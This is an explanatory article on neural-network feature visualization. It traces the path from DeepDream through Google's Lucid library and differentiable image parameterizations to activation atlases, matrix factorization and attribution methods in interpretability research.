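# Lucid, Differentiable Image Parameterizations and the path from DeepDream to Circuits

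## From DeepDream to the Lucid library

In March 2018, Google released Lucid, an open-source library for studying image-recognition neural networks through feature visualization. In this method, a researcher picks one part of a trained network, and an optimizer adjusts an image until that part responds strongly. The resulting image gives some idea of what the part detects, though researchers only later tested how much people learn from such images.

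The public first saw the method in the summer of 2015 as DeepDream, a Google program that turned clouds into birds and filled horizons with pagodas. Chris Olah, then an intern at Google, co-wrote the post that introduced the technique with two others. He kept studying what happens inside such networks, at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic. This work led from DeepDream through Lucid to the 2020 Circuits project, which examines both pictures of neurons and the connections between them.

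### The network

Nearly all of this work uses a single image classifier, known as InceptionV1 in Lucid and as GoogLeNet in the paper that introduced it, *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). It set a new state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

InceptionV1 takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour image and passes it through 22 layers of trained weights. Most of these layers are convolutional, meaning that each has a set of small feature detectors and runs every detector at every position on a grid. Each detector is called a channel. A neuron is a detector at one particular position, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. Early layers respond to edges and their orientations, middle layers to shapes and parts, and late layers to whole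 objects.

As an image passes through the network, the grid shrinks from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7 in five halvings while the number of channels grows. The layers that matter most here, such as mixed3b and mixed4a, each run detectors of three sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5) side by side with a pooling step, which summarizes small neighbourhoods, and stack the results. In Szegedy and colleagues' table, mixed4a has a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels, which makes about 100,000 neurons but only 512 different detectors. Finally, the network averages each channel over the grid and computes 1,000 class scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one.

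The Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though the researchers did not know why. Good pictures from GoogLeNet are therefore weak evidence that other networks would yield equally good ones.

### Following the gradient back to the image

Training a network means computing how its error would change with each weight, and nudging the weights accordingly. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and nudges the image. Call the image x and the activation of the chosen neuron f(x). *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

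x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

The gradient ∂f(x)/∂x has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which measures how fast the activation would rise with a small increase in that value. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass from the neuron to the pixels. The learning rate η sets the step size. The optimizer starts from random noise and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. Because the problem is not convex, it climbs to a local maximum that may not be the best possible image, and a different starting point may lead to a different one.

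*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces the idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, before DeepDream. The article is about getting it to work well, and it begins with what to maximize. In the table below, x and y are a position on the grid, z is a channel, k is a class, and a colon means every value of that index.

| Objective | Quantity to increase | What the image brings out |
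|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | one detector at one position |
| Channel | layer[:, :, z] | one detector at every position |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]² | whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | the evidence for one class |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | one class relative to all the others |

Olah and colleagues report that, in their experience, optimizing logits gives better pictures than optimizing class probabilities, the other objective in the last two rows. The standard explanation is that an optimizer can raise a class's probability without making the image look more like that class. If s denotes the logits, the log probability of class k is s_k − log Σ_j exp(s_j). An optimizer can increase this by raising s_k, or by lowering every other logit while s_k stays the same, which produces an image of nothing in particular. Olah and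 colleagues also suggest that softmax may be hard to optimize through, and they leave the question open.

The DeepDream row differs from the others because it has no specified target. The derivative of a squared activation a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so a neuron with an activation of 10 has ten times the influence on the next step that it would have with an activation of 1. This amplifies responses that are already strong. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) phrased the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first step makes it more birdlike, the bird detectors then respond more, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears. The outcome depends heavily on the photograph and the layer. Low layers add strokes and ornaments, while high layers add animals because the network had trained mostly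 on pictures of animals.

DeepDream shows what a layer responds to in a particular picture. The channel objective starts from noise and targets a detector chosen in advance, so it is better for finding out what that detector responds to. *Feature Visualization* uses this objective for most of its images, and on the basis of those images it describes neurons in the middle of the network as detectors of buttons, patches of cloth or buildings.

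### What an optimized image adds, and what it leaves out

One could also search the training photographs for those that activate a channel most, but photographs contain many things at once. If a channel's top photographs all show dogs on grass, the channel could be responding to the dog or the grass. An optimized image contains only what raised the activation. In 2015, for example, Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized an image for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells appeared with a muscular arm attached. The network had apparently learned the arm as part of the object, perhaps because it had never been shown a dumbbell without one.

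A single optimized image can mislead because it shows only one extreme case. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize several images together and add a term that favours differences between them. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, a table of which pairs of channels are active together, borrowed from artistic style transfer. They then penalize similarity between the tables. This helps with channel 143 of mixed4a, whose single image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied images mostly keep the fur and drop the eyes, which suggests that the channel is more or less a fur detector. The photographs that activate it even include one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. But the added term can also put stray eyes into an image just to make it differ from the others.

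Some channels respond to more than one subject. The varied images for channel 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. "Feature Visualization" concludes that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. It also tests random combinations of neurons, treated as directions in the space of possible activations. Many of these looked interpretable too, but at a lower rate than single neurons.

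### High-frequency noise

Optimizing plain pixels mostly produces fine-grained, glittering noise rather than the recognizable picture assumed so far. The neuron responds very strongly to this noise, which contains at best a trace of the real subject. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes deliberately chosen to make a classifier go wrong.

Part of the cause is how the network shrinks its grid. The first layer of InceptionV1 slides a 7 × 7 window over the image two pixels at a time. Along one axis, pixels fall alternately into four windows and three, so in two dimensions some pixels belong to 16 windows and others to 12 or 9. Backpropagation adds up one contribution per window, so the gradient tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular checkerboard unrelated to the subject. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest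 value in each window, adds to the problem because it sends the gradient back only to that value's position. The network halves its grid four times between the pixels and mixed4a. Olah and colleagues call this an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully understand the rest.

Researchers have tried many remedies, which the article sorts into three families. Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. One version, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Another blurs the image slightly at every step, which amounts to a penalty that grows with spatial frequency. Both also weaken real edges, which are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels too. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, does a little better.

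Transformation robustness randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each optimization step. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with every second pixel stops working when the image moves by one pixel, but an ear still works. Very small changes are enough to help. In the Lucid notebook on this noise, the image shifts by about one pixel, rotates by at most five degrees and changes size by at most a tenth.

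Learned priors constrain the image most. A second model, trained on real photographs, generates the image, and the optimizer adjusts only that model's inputs. The pictures can look photographic, but it is then hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. The dumbbell's arm is informative because the 2015 post imposed only a mild constraint, roughly that neighbouring pixels should be correlated as in natural images. If a generator trained on photographs of weightlifters had drawn the picture, the arm could have come from the generator and would not have been evidence about the network.

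Without any constraint, the optimization produces an adversarial pattern that no camera would record, while the strongest possible constraint turns the method back into a search through real photographs, with all their accidental correlations. Choosing a point in between is a judgement call that can't be based on the activation alone, because the constraints that make the picture more useful also lower the score. In Lucid's tutorial, channel 476 of mixed4a reaches a score of about 2,420 after 512 steps without any transformations, 1,853 with slight jitter, and 1,196 with heavy shifting, scaling and rotation.

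*Feature Visualization* uses fairly light regularization. It optimizes each image for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding away. The optimizer also adjusts Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours instead of pixels, which has a large effect of its own.

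### Lucid

Lucid implements this method in four parts that a researcher can change separately: the model, the objective, the parameterization (the numbers from which the program computes the image) and the transformations.

The shortest useful call to Lucid's render_vis function passes it a loaded copy of InceptionV1 and the text "mixed4a_pre_relu:476", which specifies a channel objective for channel 476 of mixed4a. The "pre_relu" part selects the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, because a neuron stuck at zero would pass no gradient back to the image. All other settings use their defaults. At each step, the program builds an image from the current parameters, transforms it at random, runs it through the network as far as mixed4a, averages the channel's activations over the grid, and uses the gradient to update the parameters. After 512 steps, it displays the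 image and its score, which was 1,151 in the tutorial's run.

Variations take about a line of code. Users can add objectives together, so optimizing the sum of channels 476 and 465 produces an image that shows how the two detectors combine. Penalties are added the same way, as terms with a negative weight. Passing an empty list of transformations brings the noise back. Users can also choose models other than InceptionV1, since version 0.3 of Lucid offered 27 vision models through one interface.

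Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer and the first author of the DeepDream post, wrote the code on which the experiments in *Feature Visualization* are based. He, Olah and Ludwig Schubert then refined it into Lucid. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the public repository dates from 25 January 2018. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid on 6 March in a Google blog post with the same title as the article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They described it as a library "building off our work on DeepDream" and released a set of notebooks with it. The notebooks run in a browser on Google's Colab service, so readers could reproduce or alter the article's pictures without installing anything.

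Google released Lucid, though some press reports credit OpenAI. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) does so in its headline, two years after Lucid became public. Microscope, a browsable collection of neuron visualizations, was OpenAI's, and Olah worked at OpenAI by then.

### Present state and successors

Lucid no longer runs easily because it depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Its maintainers, who were volunteers by the end, never added support for version 2. Colab users could once switch back to version 1 with a one-line command, but Colab dropped the command, which led one user to port a copy of Lucid to TensorFlow 2. The original repository last changed in February 2023 and is now archived.

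Most researchers who want to use the same method today would look to PyTorch, a competitor to TensorFlow. The closest equivalent there is Lucent, a port of Lucid from May 2020 that keeps its structure, including the render_vis call. Lucent may not be reliable, however. Ecosyste.ms lists a change as recent as March 2025, but the developers still label it "pre-alpha", and the maintainer of a fork considers the original abandoned and reports that it fails with the current libraries in Colab.

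Work stalled on a more official successor, a module called Optim for Captum, an established interpretability library for PyTorch. Schubert conceived the module, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim developed it with help from Olah and Narine Kokhlikyan. Captum's description presents it as a continuation of the Lucid team's research, with tools for extracting circuits as well as making images. However, eleven of its pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from the spring of 2022 were still open more than a year later, and Captum's *API Reference* does not list the module. Captum's release 0.9.0 is mainly a collection of attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output.

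Horama is a smaller PyTorch library that implements its own method, MACO. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because they thought the older approach relied too much on tricks and worked poorly on deeper networks. MACO fixes the strength of every spatial frequency in the image and lets the optimizer change only the phases, that is, where the waves line up, so high-frequency noise cannot grow beyond its fixed share. Horama's developers recommend Lucent for code faithful to the original work and a separate toolbox, Xplique, for TensorFlow; they do not present Horama as a replacement for Lucid.

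Other recent tools have moved away from optimized pictures. *Prisma* (2025) supports more than 75 vision models, many of them transformers, a newer design than InceptionV1. It is mainly for recording activations, analysing circuits and training sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activations down into separate features.

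## Optimizing something other than pixels

By default, Lucid adjusts Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, Distill, July 2018) presents this as one case of a much more general method.

Call the adjustable numbers θ, the image x = g(θ) and the objective f(x). Backpropagation already gives the gradient of f for every pixel. If g is differentiable, meaning that a small change in θ produces a small and computable change in the pixels, the chain rule carries the gradient one stage further back:

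∂f/∂θ = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂f/∂x

So g can be an inverse Fourier transform, a small neural network or a program that renders a 3D model.

Differentiable Image Parameterizations gives four reasons why changing the parameterization can change the result even though the objective stays the same. A new parameterization can make the optimization easier, change which of several solutions the optimizer reaches, rule out some images, or let the optimizer work on an object that isn't an image. The evidence is almost entirely pictures, with no scores or user tests, so a reader can see that the effects exist but not how large or dependable they are.

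### Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours

The argument that a different parameterization can make optimization easier dates from *Feature Visualization*. Suppose the image is x = Aθ for some fixed matrix A. A gradient step on θ moves the image by η·AAᵀ·∂f/∂x, while a step on the pixels moves it by η·∂f/∂x. The new parameterization therefore multiplies the gradient by AAᵀ, which is known as preconditioning. If A is invertible, the same images are optimal, but the direction of steepest ascent changes.

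*Feature Visualization* recommends coordinates in which the data are uncorrelated and equal in scale. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so pixels are a poor choice. The Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, and if the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbour is the same everywhere in the image, the coefficients of different waves are uncorrelated. Photographs have much more energy in broad waves than in fine ones, so Lucid multiplies each coefficient by a factor that falls with frequency. If one wave's factor is ten times another's, plain gradient descent moves it 100 times as far for the same gradient, because the factor enters twice. (With Adam's separate step sizes, the ratio is closer to ten.)

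Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training set and applied a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix into LLᵀ, where L is triangular. The optimizer adjusts three uncorrelated numbers c, and the program computes the colour as L·c.

The resulting pictures looked better and developed faster, but Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up optimization or also leads to a different picture. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it might eventually have produced the same picture. Yet with every other regularizer off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The question still seems unsettled. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*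 says only that the Fourier version "potentially" alters which solution the optimizer reaches.

### Style transfer without VGG

The 2018 article applied these coordinates to style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced the method. It optimizes an image x to match a content image x_c in one respect and a style image x_s in another. Let F_ik be the activation of channel i at position k in some layer. In the notation of Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, the quantity to minimize is α·L_content + β·L_style, where

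L_content = ½ Σ_ik (F_ik(x) − F_ik(x_c))²

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

L_style = Σ_layers w/(4D²M²) · Σ_ij (G_ij(x) − G_ij(x_s))²

Here D is the number of channels in a layer, M the number of positions and w the layer's weight. The content loss compares activations position by position, so a tower has to stay where it was. The Gram matrix G, which is also used to vary feature visualizations, sums over positions and so ignores layout. If a detector for blue and a detector for swirls tend to respond at the same places in a painting, their entry in G is large, and shuffling the positions would not change it.

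Almost everyone used a version of VGG, a 2014 image classifier, for style transfer because other networks gave poor results. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues kept the losses and changed only the coordinates used to represent the image during optimization. This gave appealing pictures with InceptionV1, using mixed3b for content and five layers from conv2d2 to mixed4c for style. Their version also transforms the image at random at each step, which not all style transfer programs do. Even with these transformations, optimizing plain pixels gave a much worse result, so the coordinates must have contributed.

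It is less clear why VGG didn't need this help. One hypothesis was that VGG, being very large, keeps information that other classifiers discard. Another was that other networks shrink their grids too aggressively and lose spatial detail. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues suspected that the checkerboard patterns in most modern networks' gradients also played a part, but did not test this.

Later work gives some reason to doubt their suspicion. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial examples, and style transfer improved drastically. Nakano chose the best output for each network by hand after a small search over settings. One explanation is that ordinary networks respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, and that the random transformations in the 2018 version help by destroying these patterns.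 The robust network's pictures still contained artefacts that may be checkerboards, which suggests that checkerboards are a separate problem. In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much small changes to an image can alter a layer's output, and found that the early layers of VGG, which style transfer relies on, were almost as stable as those of the robust ResNet.

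Wang and colleagues instead blame residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Removing them from a ResNet-50 greatly improved style transfer, and adding them to a VGG-like network made it much worse. The shortcuts let a few activations grow very large from layer to layer. Those activations dominate the Gram matrix, so the optimizer reproduces only a few patterns. This is the best-controlled of these experiments, but it can't explain the 2018 result, since InceptionV1 has no residual connections. Wang and colleagues also note that VGG works about as well with random weights as with trained ones, which makes it hard to attribute VGG's advantage to anything it learned. That advantage may well have several causes.

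### Frames with a shared part

To see how two neurons interact, a researcher can optimize a row of images, gradually shifting the objective from one neuron to the other. But each image starts from its own random noise, so an eye may be at the top left of one image and the bottom right of the next. These differences in layout hide the smaller differences the researcher wants to see.

The solution in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, which Olah developed from an earlier version in *Feature Visualization*, is to compute frame i as

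P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every frame uses the same P_shared, usually at a lower resolution, and has its own full-resolution P_unique. Any set of frames is still possible, but aligned sets become easier to reach. In other words, sharing enlarges their basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimizer ends up there.

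The article illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, that each minimize L(z) = (z² − 1)². This loss has two equally good minima, 1 and −1, and its slope is 4z(z² − 1). If x starts at 0.6 and y at −0.1, separate gradient descent takes x to 1 and y to −1, so the pair ends unaligned. The alternative is to optimize u₁, u₂ and s, where x = u₁ + s, y = u₂ + s and s starts at zero. Because s receives both slopes, each variable moves according to twice its own slope plus the other's. The initial slope is −1.536 at x and 0.396 at y. With a step size of 0.05, y first changes by −0.05 × (2 × 0.396 − 1.536), or about +0.037, which moves it towards zero instead of away from it. After three steps y is about 0.017, positive like x, and the pair ends at (1, 1).

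The unaligned solutions still exist. If the pair starts at (0.6, −0.6), the two slopes cancel in s, and the pair ends at (1, −1) as before. With images, too, sharing alone aligned the frames much better but not perfectly. For their final animation, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues added a penalty on differences between adjacent frames, which does change the objective.

### An image computed by a small network

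A compositional pattern producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes a position (x, y) and returns a colour (r, g, b). Running it at every point of a grid produces a picture. People had mostly evolved these networks artificially. Differentiable Image Parameterizations (2018) trains them by gradient descent instead, backpropagating from a neuron in InceptionV1 through the image to the CPPN's weights.

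Optimizing the weights of a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) instead of pixels restricts which images are possible. The published version has eight hidden layers and 8,451 parameters, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. The network can't set each pixel independently, so it can't easily produce high-frequency noise, and the optimization runs without random transformations. The resulting images consist of smooth, glowing curves that the article compares to light paintings. Their look depends heavily on the CPPN's design, including its activation function and its depth, with deeper networks giving finer detail. The images are attractive as art, but they are hard to use as evidence about a neuron because much of what a viewer sees comes from the CPPN.

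A CPPN has no fixed resolution. After training on a 224-pixel grid, it can compute colours for an 800-pixel grid or any other. The CPPN interpolates the extra detail, though, because its training used InceptionV1's responses to only the 224-pixel version.

Two trained CPPNs with the same architecture can also be blended by using the weights (1 − t)·w_a + t·w_b and moving t from 0 to 1. The shapes in the image bend and move as t changes, because each weight affects the whole image. Blending pixels would only fade one picture into the other.

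### Transparent images and 3D objects

InceptionV1 accepts only flat colour images, but the optimizer can work on something with more degrees of freedom if each step turns it into such an image at random. To make a semi-transparent picture, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues gave every pixel an opacity a between 0 and 1 and blended the picture with a background:

output = colour · a + background · (1 − a)

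With a constant black background, transparency would be another way to paint black. Differentiable Image Parameterizations therefore draws a new random background at every step, so an area can stay transparent only if almost anything could appear there without much effect on the neuron.

The optimizer has full control over the image only where the picture is opaque, so by default it makes everything opaque. To prevent this, the article multiplies the objective by (1 − mean opacity). Suppose that clearing another tenth of the picture would lower the activation from 100 to 80. If the mean opacity is 0.9, the score rises from 100 × 0.1 = 10 to 80 × 0.2 = 16, so the optimizer clears the area. If the mean opacity is 0.2, the score would fall from 80 to 72, so the area stays opaque. The parts that remain visible are roughly those the neuron responds to, which an ordinary feature visualization can't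 separate from filler.

The same approach works for painting a 3D model, which is a mesh of triangles coloured by a flat image called the texture. A UV map assigns each corner of each triangle a point (u, v) in the texture. Optimizing the texture as an ordinary picture and then wrapping it around the model leaves visible seams, and the patterns vary in size and direction from one patch to the next.

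Each step renders the 3D model from a random angle and passes the image to InceptionV1. Backpropagation gives a gradient for each pixel of the image. Because each pixel can be traced to a point on the texture, the gradient can pass back through the UV map and update the texture there. Over many views, patterns begin to continue across the texture's seams. The shape of the 3D model stays fixed.

For style transfer, the program renders each view twice, once with the original texture to provide the content and once with the new texture. Optimizing each view separately pushes the whole style into every view. With Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style image, stars appeared in all of them. To prevent this, the program computes the style loss from a running average of the Gram matrices over recent views, but sends the gradient only to the current view. If recent views already have enough stars,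 adding more to the current one reduces the loss less. This also saves memory because the program never has to process several views at once, and the same method allows style transfer on flat images of more than 10 million pixels with one consumer graphics card. In one example, a rabbit's eyes stayed in place and became star-like swirls.

### What the idea led to

The most direct descendant is text-to-3D generation. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) took the term "differentiable image parameterization" from the 2018 article. Here θ is the weights of a neural radiance field, a network that gives a density and a colour for each point in space, and g renders the field from a random viewpoint. The optimizer therefore shapes the geometry as well as the surface.

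The objective is also different. Instead of a classifier's neuron, DreamFusion uses Imagen, a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images that match a caption. Each step adds random noise ε to a rendered view, and Imagen predicts that noise given the caption. The update for θ is the average of

w(t) · (predicted noise − ε) · ∂x/∂θ

where t sets the amount of noise and w(t) is a weight. The difference in brackets indicates how the view should change to look more plausible for the caption, so there is no need to backpropagate through Imagen itself. Constraining the images still mattered. DreamFusion could satisfy the word "squirrel" by drawing a squirrel on a flat surface, so Poole and colleagues sometimes render the object in plain white under a random light, which reveals its shape. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) uses the same formulation for a different representation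 of the scene.

Feature visualization itself finally got a numerical comparison in 2023, when *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* tested the phase-only method MACO against the 2017 Fourier method on three newer networks. It measured how often six other classifiers recognized the class that each picture was meant to show, and MACO did better in all 18 combinations of network and classifier. For pictures made from a vision transformer called FlexiViT, one classifier was right 96% of the time with MACO and 52% with the Fourier method.

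In the same work, 174 people tried to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more. Those who had seen MACO's pictures did significantly better than those who had seen the Fourier ones, and the Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no pictures. This is serious evidence against the older parameterization, though the test used VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, not InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues also caution that realistic pictures are not necessarily good explanations, because a network may rely on patterns with an unnatural spectrum, and MACO cannot produce those.

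*Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph and exaggerates what a neuron responds to in it, found that MACO's images on InceptionV1 were slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier version's, apparently because MACO's constraint was too tight. The rest of that work therefore uses the Fourier version. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a classifier's decision, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a new method, EnergyDPS, for units inside a network.

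Researchers have since begun to study CPPNs themselves, since each hidden neuron can be drawn in full as an image over all positions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two CPPNs that draw the same skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved the first by choosing pictures they liked, and Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to copy its output. The two skulls look identical, but the evolved network represents their left-right symmetry from early on, while the trained one shows none until its last layer. Changing one weight of the evolved network may open the mouth or close an eye, whereas in the trained network it only distorts the picture. These findings may not hold for the CPPNs of 2018, which were trained to excite a neuron rather than copy a picture, but those were also trained by gradient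 descent on a single fixed objective.

A CPPN's design and training can both affect how well organized it is. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent reaches well-organized CPPNs only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network that tries to compress the CPPN's hidden activations, and reward the CPPN for making them easy to compress. The hidden patterns behind a picture of a butterfly then follow its symmetry more closely. That comparison is again visual, but Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, which generalized to unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

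## From single neurons to whole layers

A feature visualization gives some idea of what a neuron responds to, but not of how the network uses that response. When Olah and Satyanarayan announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018, they named this as the gap in the previous year's work on single neurons. They built the visualizations into interactive displays that also show how strongly each neuron fired on a particular photograph and how much it affected the result.

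### The cube and its slices

Given a photograph, a layer produces a block of numbers that Olah and Satyanarayan describe as a cube. Two axes give the position on the grid and the third gives the channel, so the cube for mixed4a measures 14 × 14 × 512. Each cell holds one neuron's activation. A column through all the channels at one position, called a spatial activation, holds 512 responses to one patch of the photograph. A flat slice holds one channel's responses at all 196 positions and works as a heatmap over the photograph.

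On its own, a column amounts to a list of facts like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which Olah and Satyanarayan say is not much help even to experts. A semantic dictionary lists the same activations with a picture in place of each index. This requires a feature visualization of every channel in the layer, which takes a few hours to compute but only has to be done once. For a chosen position, the program then sorts the channels by activation and shows the strongest ones with their pictures. The main example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy next to a kitten, and its dictionary has entries that look like a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur.

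Pictures preserve detail that shorter word labels would lose. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. A picture can also represent a pattern that has no name. But the dictionary relies on each channel meaning roughly the same thing in every photograph, which isn't true of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

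The optimizer can also visualize a whole column at once by searching for an image whose activations point in the same direction. Repeating this at every position turns the photograph into a grid of small pictures. Olah and Satyanarayan scale each picture by the overall strength of its column to show where the layer responded most. The grid shows simple edges in early layers and ears, snouts and legs in later ones.

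### How much a neuron contributed

None of this shows which responses mattered for the answer. For that, the article uses attribution, an estimate of how much one part of a network contributed to another part or to the output. Its formula is the simplest available. If a is a neuron's activation, the neuron's attribution to a class is

a · ∂logit/∂a

that is, the activation multiplied by the rate at which the class's logit rises with it. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4 and each extra unit would raise the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.5. Its attribution is 2. A grass neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.02 gets only 0.2, although it fired much more strongly, and a pointed-ear neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.4 gets −1.2. Attributions can be added up, over all the channels at one position or over all the positions of one channel.

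In the puppy photograph, the floppy-ear detector fires and has a positive attribution to both "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". Moving the cursor over the channel shows a heatmap of where it fired, and clicking on it shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed most to it and the channels in later layers that it supports. A traditional saliency map marks only the pixels that counted most towards one class, so it might highlight the ear without showing whether the network had responded to an ear or just to a patch of pale fur.

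GoogLeNet's max pooling produces the same checkerboard noise in these gradients as in feature visualization. To reduce it when attributing to positions, Olah and Satyanarayan divide the gradient among a pooling window's inputs in proportion to their activations, instead of giving it all to the largest, and cancel the remaining checkerboard. The resulting displays use a smoothed version of the network's gradient.

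A more basic weakness is that the formula uses the gradient only at the neuron's present activation, as if the gradient had been the same all the way up from zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the formula gives x no credit for the rise in f, even though x caused all of it.

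### Path dependence

As a remedy, Sundararajan and colleagues propose choosing a starting point, or baseline, and adding up the gradients along a path from there to the actual input. The attributions then always sum to the total change in the output, but their individual values can depend on the path.

Suppose f = xy and we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If x changes first, f stays at 0 because y is still 0. When y then changes, f rises from 0 to 1, so y gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to x.

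| Method | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|
| x changes first, then y | 0 | 1 |
| y changes first, then x | 1 | 0 |
| Both change together, in a straight line | ½ | ½ |
| Activation times gradient at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the method in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and here it hands out twice as much credit as there is.

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. A rival method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, also treats identical inputs equally, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. The straight line gives all the credit to the first input, while the averaging method splits it equally between them.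 Sundararajan and colleagues admit that choosing between these answers seems "somewhat subjective". I take this to mean that the objection is about more than bad approximations, because there may be no single correct way to divide credit when inputs interact.

Olah and Satyanarayan answer this objection mainly by arguing that the mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, and in a linear function the path makes no difference. If f = 2x + 3y, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x a credit of 2 and y a credit of 3 by any path. For layers further apart, they say that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they don't believe path dependence dominates.

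The first part of the reply is strong, but it doesn't cover the floppy-ear example, in which several layers lie between the detector in mixed4d and the class scores. That example depends on the second part, which the article supports with experience but no measurements. Olah and Satyanarayan are fairly open about this, and think all current attribution methods may be slightly wrong. They designed their displays so that a better method could be substituted, and suggest that an interface could show how much each attribution depends on the path.

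### Grouping neurons for one photograph

Even with pictures and attributions, a layer has too many neurons to go through. Looking only at channels hides where they fired, and looking only at positions hides which detectors fired there. Olah and Satyanarayan therefore let an algorithm choose the groups. They flatten the cube into a matrix A with a row for each position and a column for each channel, which for mixed4a is 196 × 512. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

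A ≈ S · C

With six groups, S is 196 × 6 and C is 6 × 512, so about 4,200 numbers replace about 100,000. Each column of S is a heatmap of where one group is active. Each row of C lists how much of each channel belongs to one group, and the optimizer can render this mixture as a single image.

Attribution works for groups of neurons as it does for single neurons. Of six groups in mixed4d on the puppy and kitten photograph, two each add an estimated 3.7 or 3.8 to the "Labrador retriever" logit and slightly reduce the "tiger cat" logit. Another reduces "Labrador retriever" by 2.1 and adds 0.8 to "tiger cat".

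Because the factorization allows no negative entries, groups can add to one another but never cancel out. This makes the approximation less efficient, but in Olah and Satyanarayan's experience the groups are more independent and meaningful. A researcher can also factorize the attributions instead of the activations, to give more weight to what caused the current answer than to what the layer detected.

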